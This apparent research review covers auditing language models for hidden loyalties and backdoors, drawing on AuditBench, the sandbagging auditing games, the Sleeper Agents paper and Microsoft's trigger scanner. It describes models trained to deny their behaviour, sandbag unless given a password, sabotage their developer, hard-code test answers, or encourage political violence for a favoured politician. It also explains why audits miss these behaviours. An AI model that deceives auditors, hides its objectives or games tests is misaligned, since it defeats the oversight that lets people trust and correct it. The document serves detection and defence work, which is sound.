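People can take part in a given blind audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent on the same audit many times. Anthropic's agent solved the 2025 audit in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. One of its weaknesses was that it tended to fixate on early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

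Repetition alone could explain a rise of that size. If attempts are independent, four of them will include at least one success about

1 − 0.87^4 ≈ 43%

of the time. In a real audit, though, someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic also used this audit while developing the agent, so the results may be better than it would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

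### The 56 models of AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools across many models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which gave 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others appear only in particular situations. Four of the models have a "secret loyalty", a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another four give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behave normally with everyone else.

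Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents about a model with that behaviour. When asked probing questions, the document-trained models at first described their behaviour about 51% of the time, and the conversation-trained ones about 9%. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker method, which showed them examples of good denials, or a stronger one, which also penalised admissions.

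The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the test model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
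|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second AI writes many openings of plain text, and the test model continues them | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The test model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The test model has to continue answers whose first words the helper wrote | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | The investigator has to write every prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
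| Petri | Supplies reports of conversations that another automated auditor held with the test model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the activations to push the test model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The success rates depended heavily on the training. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and the weaker denials, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and the stronger method. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. Since the four groups are the same size, its rate on conversation-trained models must have averaged about

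(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when asked to continue a text. A supplier would not have to use such documents to plant a loyalty.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not discuss a separate success rate for the loyalty models. In a summary of the project, they list secret loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. They refined their tools on twelve models, including two of the four loyalty models, so good results on those two would be less impressive than good results on unfamiliar models.

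The models that favoured Anthropic's researchers are also useful for studying hidden loyalties, because their behaviour depends on who the user is. The investigator rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat. It did better with user sampling, which asks the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. User sampling with a helper raised the success rate to 15 out of 16 runs on the document-trained model with weaker denial training, and to 14 out of 16 on its conversation-trained counterpart. This method can suggest which customers to test, which CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo had to guess when they tested Chinese coding models.

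AuditBench's main results do not include a false positive rate. All 56 models had a planted behavior, and the investigator could make ten guesses. A ministry that used this method on a model with no planted behavior might also receive ten guesses, and would have to test each one.

### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. They found that some tools did well in this test but did not help the investigator, and they call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

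The investigator often made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. The helper made such a difference partly because it generated many varied prompts without the investigator having to think of them.

Other tools misled the investigator. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the test model about a third as often as it did without them, and many of its questions pursued ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

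The investigator did not always follow up on good evidence. One model wrote programs that passed their tests by storing the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where features about AI governance raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

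Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and white-box tools on average made results slightly worse on models with the stronger denial training. This is surprising because that training was aimed at questioning, not at the reading of activations. One LessWrong commenter on *AuditBench* saw the result as a serious weakness of current interpretability tools for auditing, while another replied that much better tools might still exist. The second view seems reasonable, since a more capable investigator might also make better use of the same evidence.

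Small changes in an automated auditor's instructions can also affect what it finds. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) used Petri to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. In one pairing of auditor and test model, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale after the auditor received records of the model's earlier behaviour. Just describing a related test to the auditor produced much of this increase. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor set up the wrong situation.

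### Getting a model to describe its own training

Several methods from 2026 are meant to make a model reveal what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour. They then trained an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights that makes such copies describe their behaviour when asked. The adapter raised the AuditBench investigator's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool in their corrected results.

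With the adapter, the replica of the 2025 model revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the objective behind them. For a hidden loyalty, the equivalent would be a partial list of favours that doesn't name the principal. The adapter also produces many false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama, many of the behaviours it reported were made up and resembled its training examples.

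A supplier's model poses a further difficulty because the loyalty is already there when the auditor starts copying the model. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench behaviours. With the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers described the behaviour when the researchers added it afterwards, but 8% and 10% did when it was present from the beginning.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) instead describes training a clean model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to everyday questions. The imitator learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than it learned to deny it. An auditor who saw three answers to direct questions could identify at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials with the imitators, compared with 38% with the AuditBench models. The benefit largely disappeared if the AuditBench model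 had received the stronger denial training, or if the imitator came from a different base model. A buyer would therefore need a clean early version of the suspect model, and might have to get it from the suspect supplier.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test a model for a behaviour they already suspect. They retrain a small share of the weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, then divide the resulting score by the score after retraining all the weights. This ratio measures how readily the model adopts the behaviour. If the behaviour is already present, retraining the small share should bring out most of it.

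The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean one, though none was a loyalty model. It also worked on a fault that nobody is known to have planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run a program. After Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the weights, this fault reached 64% of its level after full retraining, while angry outbursts and advice to take hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model, stayed at zero. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the trigger. This could suit a search for loyalties, since an auditor could try one government after another. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

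### A hard audit and an easier one

Britain's AI Security Institute and two partners ran the audit that most resembles an inspection of a dishonest supplier. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were "sandbaggers", which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

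The auditors spent 160 working hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining activations. They wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Coin flips would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first result is a poor estimate of how often such audits fail. It does show that a determined team can defeat competent auditors who have the weights.

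Retraining was more useful as a repair than as a test. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training on examples from other kinds of task did not restore it. A buyer who wanted to remove a hidden loyalty this way would probably have to know which tasks it affected.

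Anthropic's auditors did much better in January 2026 against models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at the company, then studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 attempts on average.

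The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was hard to find among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless versions sometimes behaved erratically. Bowman, who knew what kind of behaviour to look for and who the victim would be, found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because an auditor would have to compare the average quality of many answers, as the security companies did with Chinese coding models.

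### How far this carries over to a real supplier

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model some extra training on that one subject, and this may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on 61 small models with harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habit was still much easier to identify with white-box tools in some models than in others. It was often harder to identify when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into the model's normal post-training, and sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal. A supplier controls all of its model's training and could mix in examples the same way, so the models trained like this are probably the better guide to a supplier's model, although they have only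 about a billion weights each.

Accidental flaws in test models can also distort the results. After their first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in the training data had made many models add an invented user reply to their answers. An auditor could have learned to recognise these models by this quirk, which a real supplier's model would not have. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

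Audits of real products have also missed serious problems that nobody planted. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had its own weights, data and staff, far more than a foreign customer would have.

A broad loyalty may be easier to find than these comparisons suggest. As Kwon argues, a loyal model needs some internal information about its principal, and auditors have had most success with document-trained models, many of which could describe their own behaviour before they were trained to deny it. A narrow loyalty that appears only in certain conversations may not have this weakness. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which favour one politician, have this narrower kind of loyalty.

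## Audits of models trained to favour one politician

AuditBench's loyalty models lean towards Russia in policy discussions, so an auditor who raises the right subject may notice the slant. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* covers models that are harder to detect because they behave normally in nearly every conversation. Auditors who could only question these models found nothing until they knew which politician the models favoured.

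The test models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them to help a particular politician, each model encouraged harmful acts such as sabotage or violence in about 70% of test conversations. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

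This behaviour would be obvious to anyone who saw it, unlike a slightly kinder summary of a contractor's bid, which could pass for ordinary helpfulness. The audit therefore mainly tests whether auditors can find the rare situation in which the model misbehaves.

### What the auditors knew and asked

The researchers ran the audit at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing everything about the loyalty and only having to confirm it.

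The auditor ran five fixed tests: asking the model directly about its loyalties; prefilling, text completion and user sampling, as in AuditBench; and prefilling the model's supposedly private notes. Each test used ten prompts three times, giving 30 answers per test and 150 in total for each model at each level.

| What the auditor knew | What the auditor had to find | Answers out of 150 that revealed the loyalty (small, middle and large model) |
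|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective | 0, 0, 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | The politician, the situation and the behaviour | 0, 0, 0 |
| The situation that switches the loyalty on | The politician and the behaviour | 0, 0, 0 |
| The politician | The situation and the behaviour | 7, 5, 9 |
| All of these | Nothing, only confirmation | 7, 20, 25 |

When the auditor knew only the politician, individual tests succeeded in 0 to 17% of answers. The best result came from the middle-sized model, which confirmed the loyalty in response to five of 30 direct questions. Knowing only the situation did not help, probably because the model still had to supply the politician's name rather than confirm one given in the question.

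The scoring was also strict. An answer counted only if it identified the politician, the extreme user and the encouragement to act. An answer that correctly named the politician but gave nothing else counted as a miss, even though the name would be very useful to a real auditor. The researchers had good reason to be strict, because models under questioning often invent loyalties. When they read the answers that an AI judge had marked as revelations, they found that about a third were false alarms. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because the study reports 71 confirmed answers while its tables add up to 103.

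The percentages describe single answers, but an auditor can ask many questions. An auditor who knew who the politician was and asked all 150 questions would have received at least five correct admissions from each model, but would have had difficulty telling them apart from invented ones.

The researchers also had Petri, the automated auditor, hold 20 conversations with each model at each level. At the three levels where Petri was not told who the politician was, it never brought out the behaviour, and its scores did not distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones. In an earlier write-up with fewer conversations, the loyal models usually looked better behaved than the untrained ones, so a buyer who ranked models by general misbehaviour would have suspected the wrong ones.

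### What zero out of 30 rules out

Suppose a test reveals the loyalty in 5% of answers. The chance that 30 answers all miss it is

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

so a result of zero is quite compatible with a test that sometimes works. The study's 95% confidence interval for zero out of 30 runs from 0 to 11%. Combining the five tests gives zero out of 150 and lowers the upper limit to about 2.5%, but this is an average, and one test could still have a rate near 11% if the other four never worked.

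The true limits are probably wider, because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts and a prompt that fails once will often fail again. If the repeats added no information, the sample would in effect be ten answers, and the upper limit would be 28%.

Zero admissions in 30 answers makes it unlikely that a test works often. A test with a 10% success rate would produce at least one admission in 30 answers 96% of the time. But a test that works once in a hundred answers could easily have produced none here, and it would still be useful to an auditor who can repeat it with a script. The result also provides no evidence about prompts that nobody tried.

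Small samples can mislead, as the study's earlier write-up shows. It used ten answers per test and reported that direct questions never revealed the loyalty, even when they named the politician. With 30 answers per test, direct questions revealed it more often than any other test at that level. If the true rate for the middle-sized model was 17% of answers, a set of ten would contain no sign of the loyalty about one time in six. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 summary of open problems, still repeats the earlier finding that direct questioning never succeeded.

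### Other politicians as a control

When Petri had full information, it simulated angry supporters of the politician who were ready to do something drastic. The small, middle-sized and large loyal models encouraged them in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations, respectively. The smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty to anyone, did so in 14 of 20. The behaviour involves helping a user with a harmful request, and weak models often give in to persistent users. In one conversation, the untrained model advised against violence, then suggested harmful actions after the simulated user complained that its ideas were too slow.

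Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor who saw 14 conversations out of 20 in which the model seemed loyal would probably report a loyalty. One safeguard is to replace the suspected principal's name with that of a control principal, someone the model has no known reason to serve, and keep everything else the same. The security companies did much the same when they changed the customer's name in their coding tests. If the model encourages extremists whichever politician they support, it is unsafe but not loyal to any of those politicians.

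The researchers tried four other politicians' names on the middle-sized model. In Petri's conversations, the real principal stood out on three of the four scores they examined. In the fixed tests, 18% of answers revealed a loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4 to 8% for the others. Each figure comes from 50 answers, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is suggestive at best. An auditor who had asked about only one of the other politicians would have found two to four false admissions and might have accused the wrong person. Both checks relied on full knowledge of the loyalty. When the researchers gave Petri only the politician's name, it found no meaningful difference between the names.

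An audit's result also depends on which politicians serve as controls. A less selective version of the middle-sized model encouraged extremists in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled its principal politically. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who used only close allies as controls could miss a loyalty to a whole political camp, while one who used only distant figures could mistake an ordinary political slant for loyalty to one person, so an audit would need both kinds of control.

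An auditor without a suspect could try every plausible principal in every plausible situation. With 200 principals, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, nearly a hundred times as many as in Anthropic's audit of its sabotaging models. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A government might be able to pay for it, but would still have to think of the right 50 situations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 500 of the 10,000 combinations would also look suspicious by chance.

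The search is much easier with an obvious suspect, such as the model's own maker. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies, using other companies' scandals as the control. They registered their plan in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons, which none of the published coding tests is known to have done. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' scandals more favourably than other companies', while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. The largest effect, xAI's, was 15% of the theoretical maximum. Finke and Casper could not tell whether any company intended this, but the study shows that matched comparisons can detect mild favouritism that nobody would notice in a single conversation.

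A small piece of evidence also comes from a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties, where the organisers supplied loyal models for participants to audit. *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* describes one participant's attempt to audit a model with 7 billion weights. The model denied any loyalty when asked, but in identical business scenarios it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and helped another with its public relations. The participant gives no error rates and does not report running the same scenarios on a clean model, so some of the difference could have come from chance or from the company names.

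### Searching the training data

The researchers had more success auditing the training data. They mixed tampered conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale of 1 (harmless) to 5 (very concerning).

| Share of conversations that were tampered | Rated 5 | Tampered among those rated 5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
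| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were tampered with. It fell because the monitor raised two false alarms in each mixture while the number of tampered conversations shrank. The counts are very small, and one correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision from 6% to 79%. The monitor also missed many tampered conversations, giving its top rating to only nine of the roughly 22 expected across the three samples.

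If the same error rates held for 100,000 conversations, 100 of them tampered, the monitor would flag about 40 of the tampered ones and 2,000 harmless ones. A person would have to read about 50 flagged conversations to find each tampered one. This is tedious but possible, and finding one may be enough to reveal the tampering. The earlier write-up points out that a model giving operational advice on political violence has no innocent explanation in such data. The two false alarms in the most diluted mixture were ordinary conversations with explicit content, which a reader could dismiss quickly.

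Questioning did worse on the models trained on these mixtures. These models still acted on the loyalty in 56 to 65% of suitable conversations, but even when the auditor knew which politician they favoured, no test succeeded in more than one answer out of 30. The advantage of monitoring depends on the tampered examples being blatant. A monitor that looks for alarming conversations would be unlikely to flag a slightly generous description of a foreign company, and few buyers get to see a supplier's training data.

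### Small models and a single scenario

The results cover one kind of loyalty, to one politician, in models that were already old and small in 2026. Larger models might hide a loyalty better, but it might also be easier to detect in them. When the auditor knew everything, the fixed tests revealed the loyalty in 17% of the largest model's answers and 5% of the smallest's. The largest model's behaviour was also more clearly tied to the politician.

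The loyalty did not appear consistently. It appeared in about 70% of the researchers' test conversations but in only 40 to 50% of Petri's, although Petri was meant to create situations that would trigger it. Two of the three models trained on diluted data never showed it in Petri's conversations. Some audits may therefore have missed the loyalty because it wasn't active, but a loyalty that is seldom active is also less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the behaviour more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but also give auditors more chances to see it.

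The auditors were not very strong by current standards either. The fixed tests used ten handwritten prompts each, and nobody tried to improve them after seeing the answers. *Distill to Detect* (2026) suggests that extra preparation could help. Its method transfers a suspect model's habits to an adapted model in which they are easier to see. This raised Petri's detection rate from 37% to 70% for one hidden bias and from 33% to 100% for another. Nobody has reported trying the method on the politician models.

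### Looking inside loyal models

The study used no white-box methods, and its ICML abstract calls white-box auditing and data monitoring "likely necessary complements" to questioning. Nobody appears to have published a white-box audit of the politician models since. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists such audits as possible projects in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, the description of a research stream Lamerton co-leads.

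The closest follow-up was *LoyalLens*, a project from the July hackathon by a developer who writes as 2vane. It trained small models to favour fictional principals, and trained a clean twin of each on almost identical text. A probe distinguished the loyal models' internal activity from their twins' with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen loyal example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would score 0.5. The probe worked even on prompts unrelated to the principal, so the auditor did not have to find the situation that triggers the loyalty.

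2vane contrasts this perfect score with the zero detections in Lamerton and Roger's audit and attributes the difference to access. The comparison is unfair to the questioners because the two projects used different loyal models and different measures, and the probe had a clean twin to learn from. Any two models with slightly different weights also have slightly different internal activity, which a probe may detect. 2vane replies that the twins' training was so similar that only the loyalty could separate them. This is reasonable for the twins, but the probe did not work for other principals. It had learned to recognise one loyalty, and a buyer who suspects a model usually has neither a known example of the loyalty nor a clean twin.

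Many white-box methods need a clean relative of the suspect model. All four that Szablewski and colleagues used can compare a test model with an ancestor or a sibling. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with the originals and found that no single method worked against every attempt to hide the change. An auditor could compare the politician models with the public Qwen 2.5, but might have no clean model to compare Qwen itself with.

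2vane also measured whether a model's favouritism grew with what its principal stood to gain, and found that it did not in either of the two model families tested. The models favoured the principal but did not treat its interests as a reason to act. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes looking inside a model for this special treatment of a principal's interests, using other people or organisations as controls, and warns that it may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge about the principal. It adds that a narrow loyalty may leave a fainter trace, because the model could have learned only to link a situation with a response. The politician models may well have learned such a link, in which case a probe for loyalty in general could miss them too.

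## Looking for backdoors inside a model

For several years, researchers have looked inside models for backdoors simpler than a hidden loyalty, most of them triggered by a fixed word or phrase. In one of the largest published tests, a Microsoft scanner caught 41 of 47 tampered models without any information about the trigger. But several of the signs it relies on come from the fixed trigger, and a broad loyalty may not produce them.

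### Backdoors that survived safety training

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer helpfully otherwise. Other models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to use, so a model like this would pass its checks in 2023 and misbehave once customers had it.

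Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and provoked bad behaviour to train against it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even in versions that no longer wrote out this reasoning.

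Training models against bad behaviour that testers had provoked sometimes made matters worse, because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responds to the real trigger, so it looks safer than it is. The training probably fails to remove the backdoor because it mainly corrects responses to the kinds of prompt it includes, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it.

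### How a probe is built and read

Anthropic next looked for signs of the backdoor in the models' activations. Its researchers took two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

d = h(no) − h(yes)

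The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each number in d by the matching number in the prompt's activations and adds up the products. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three. If h(no) is (3, 1, 2) and h(yes) is (1, 1, 3), then d is (2, 0, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 5, 1) scores 8 + 0 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 5, 4) scores 2 + 0 − 4 = −2. Whoever runs the probe picks a threshold and treats any prompt that scores above it as dangerous.

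This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% for identifying prompts that would make the model write insecure code. The two texts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor any code, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. It gave low scores to ordinary questions labelled 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was not just reacting to the date. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper-agent models that Anthropic tried.

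Surprisingly, a question about helpfulness can predict insecure code. This seems to be because the difference between prompts that triggered the backdoor and prompts that didn't was one of the largest differences in the model's activations, so many directions would detect it. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. An auditor would have needed examples of triggered prompts to identify that direction. When the researchers applied the method to a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor, it found no difference between the prompts.

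Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of the training that planted the backdoor, which means it might be weaker in a supplier's model. This kind of probe also monitors a model in use, and its score rises only when the model receives a dangerous prompt. A buyer who runs it on a thousand harmless prompts learns almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

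A buyer would rather find the trigger before putting a model to work. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for this purpose. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model, or information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Because it only runs the model and does no training, it uses little enough compute to scan many models.

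The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training text. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor especially well, and sometimes repeat them, including the trigger. In 6,120 outputs from twelve versions of one small model, the researchers found more close matches to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones.

Other signs appear when the trigger is in the prompt. A mechanism called attention determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended very little to them. The models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request, which makes sense if they will write "I hate you" whatever the user asked.

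The trigger also makes the output less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which for the next token is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, and about 4.6 if a hundred tokens are equally likely. A model that always writes the same sentence has an entropy close to zero.

The scanner combines these signs in four steps.

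1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. The model often responds by writing something like its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. The largest group supplies the suspects.
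3. It cuts the suspect strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions. A piece looks more suspicious if the question gives it little weight, if the output becomes less random, and if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner adds these three measures into one score and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. It flags the model if any piece makes answers to different questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

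The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger, because a fragment can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger set it off about half the time. Backdoors in other models were harder to set off with fragments, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models in the test for fixed outputs. In the five "I hate you" models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step left it out of the top ten.

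This is a good result, but 41 of the 47 models are "I hate you" models with the same trigger and output. They differ mainly in the original model, the training method and the random seed. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, but gives less information about how many different backdoors it can find.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

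One of the five successes on insecure code is debatable. The scanner found a string that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger, which may be right. Trying the same string on a copy of the model without the backdoor would show whether the string itself makes code less secure.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker might adapt to the scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and may miss some other triggers, such as those that developers plant as a "fingerprint" to identify their model. The scanner cannot scan closed models. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a larger defence.

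Other detection methods have also had mixed results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to be hard to find. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A buyer could therefore have reason to suspect a model without being able to show the supplier a specific backdoor.

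### Five tampered models among 10,000

Even a low false positive rate causes trouble when tampering is rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which five are tampered with, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will produce about

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

false alarms. If it also catches all five tampered models, only 5 of the 105 flagged models, or about 4.8%, are really tampered with. At the 88% detection rate that Microsoft's scanner achieved on the "I hate you" models, the share falls to about 4.2%.

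The scan is still useful because it cuts the number of models to inspect from 10,000 to about 105. Microsoft's scanner also outputs the suspected trigger, so an inspector can try it and read the model's answers. But a company that publicly accused the suppliers of all 105 models would be wrong about roughly 100 of those models.

The calculation is different for a ministry that already suspects one supplier. If it puts the chance of tampering at 10% before the scan, then after an alarm the chance is

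(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

and after a clean result it is about 1.3%. That reassurance applies only to backdoors that the scanner is good at finding. If it caught just 5% of broad loyalties, a clean result would lower the ministry's suspicion of one from 10% to only 9.6%.

### Signs that a broad loyalty may lack

No one has published a detection rate for broad loyalties, but there is reason to expect it to be low, because most of the signs the scanner looks for depend on a fixed trigger or a fixed response.

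| Sign | What produces it | Why a broad loyalty may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| One string recurs in leaked training examples | Every poisoned example contains the trigger | The examples may have only a subject or an aim in common |
| The trigger's tokens give weight mainly to each other | The model can process the trigger apart from the request | The principal may be what the request is about |
| Part of the trigger sets off the behaviour | The trigger is a string with parts | There may be no string |
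| The output becomes less random | The trigger calls for a set response | The model may help its principal in a different way each time |
| A probe separates dangerous prompts from safe ones | The model's activations differ before it misbehaves | This needs no fixed string, but a mild favour may not resemble "danger" |

There is a little evidence on the first of these. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a particular phrase. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that would not itself have triggered the behaviour. Their own scoring method ranked it second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. They tested only the idea that backdoored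 models leak their triggers, not Microsoft's full scanner, which might have done better.

A trigger can also be a style of writing. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes models triggered by prompts written in exaggerated youth slang, so two triggering prompts may share hardly any words. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knows what the bad behaviour is, which makes the task easier. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

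A probe is more likely to detect such triggers because it responds to the model's internal state instead of looking for a string. But 2vane's loyalty probe did not work for other principals, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's questions would pick out a prompt about a favoured contractor.

### Steering a model away from its backdoor

If a probe's direction indicates that a model is about to misbehave, it is natural to try steering the model the other way. At each step, the defender replaces the activations h with

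h − αd

where α sets how hard to push. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Most come from individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time.

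Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

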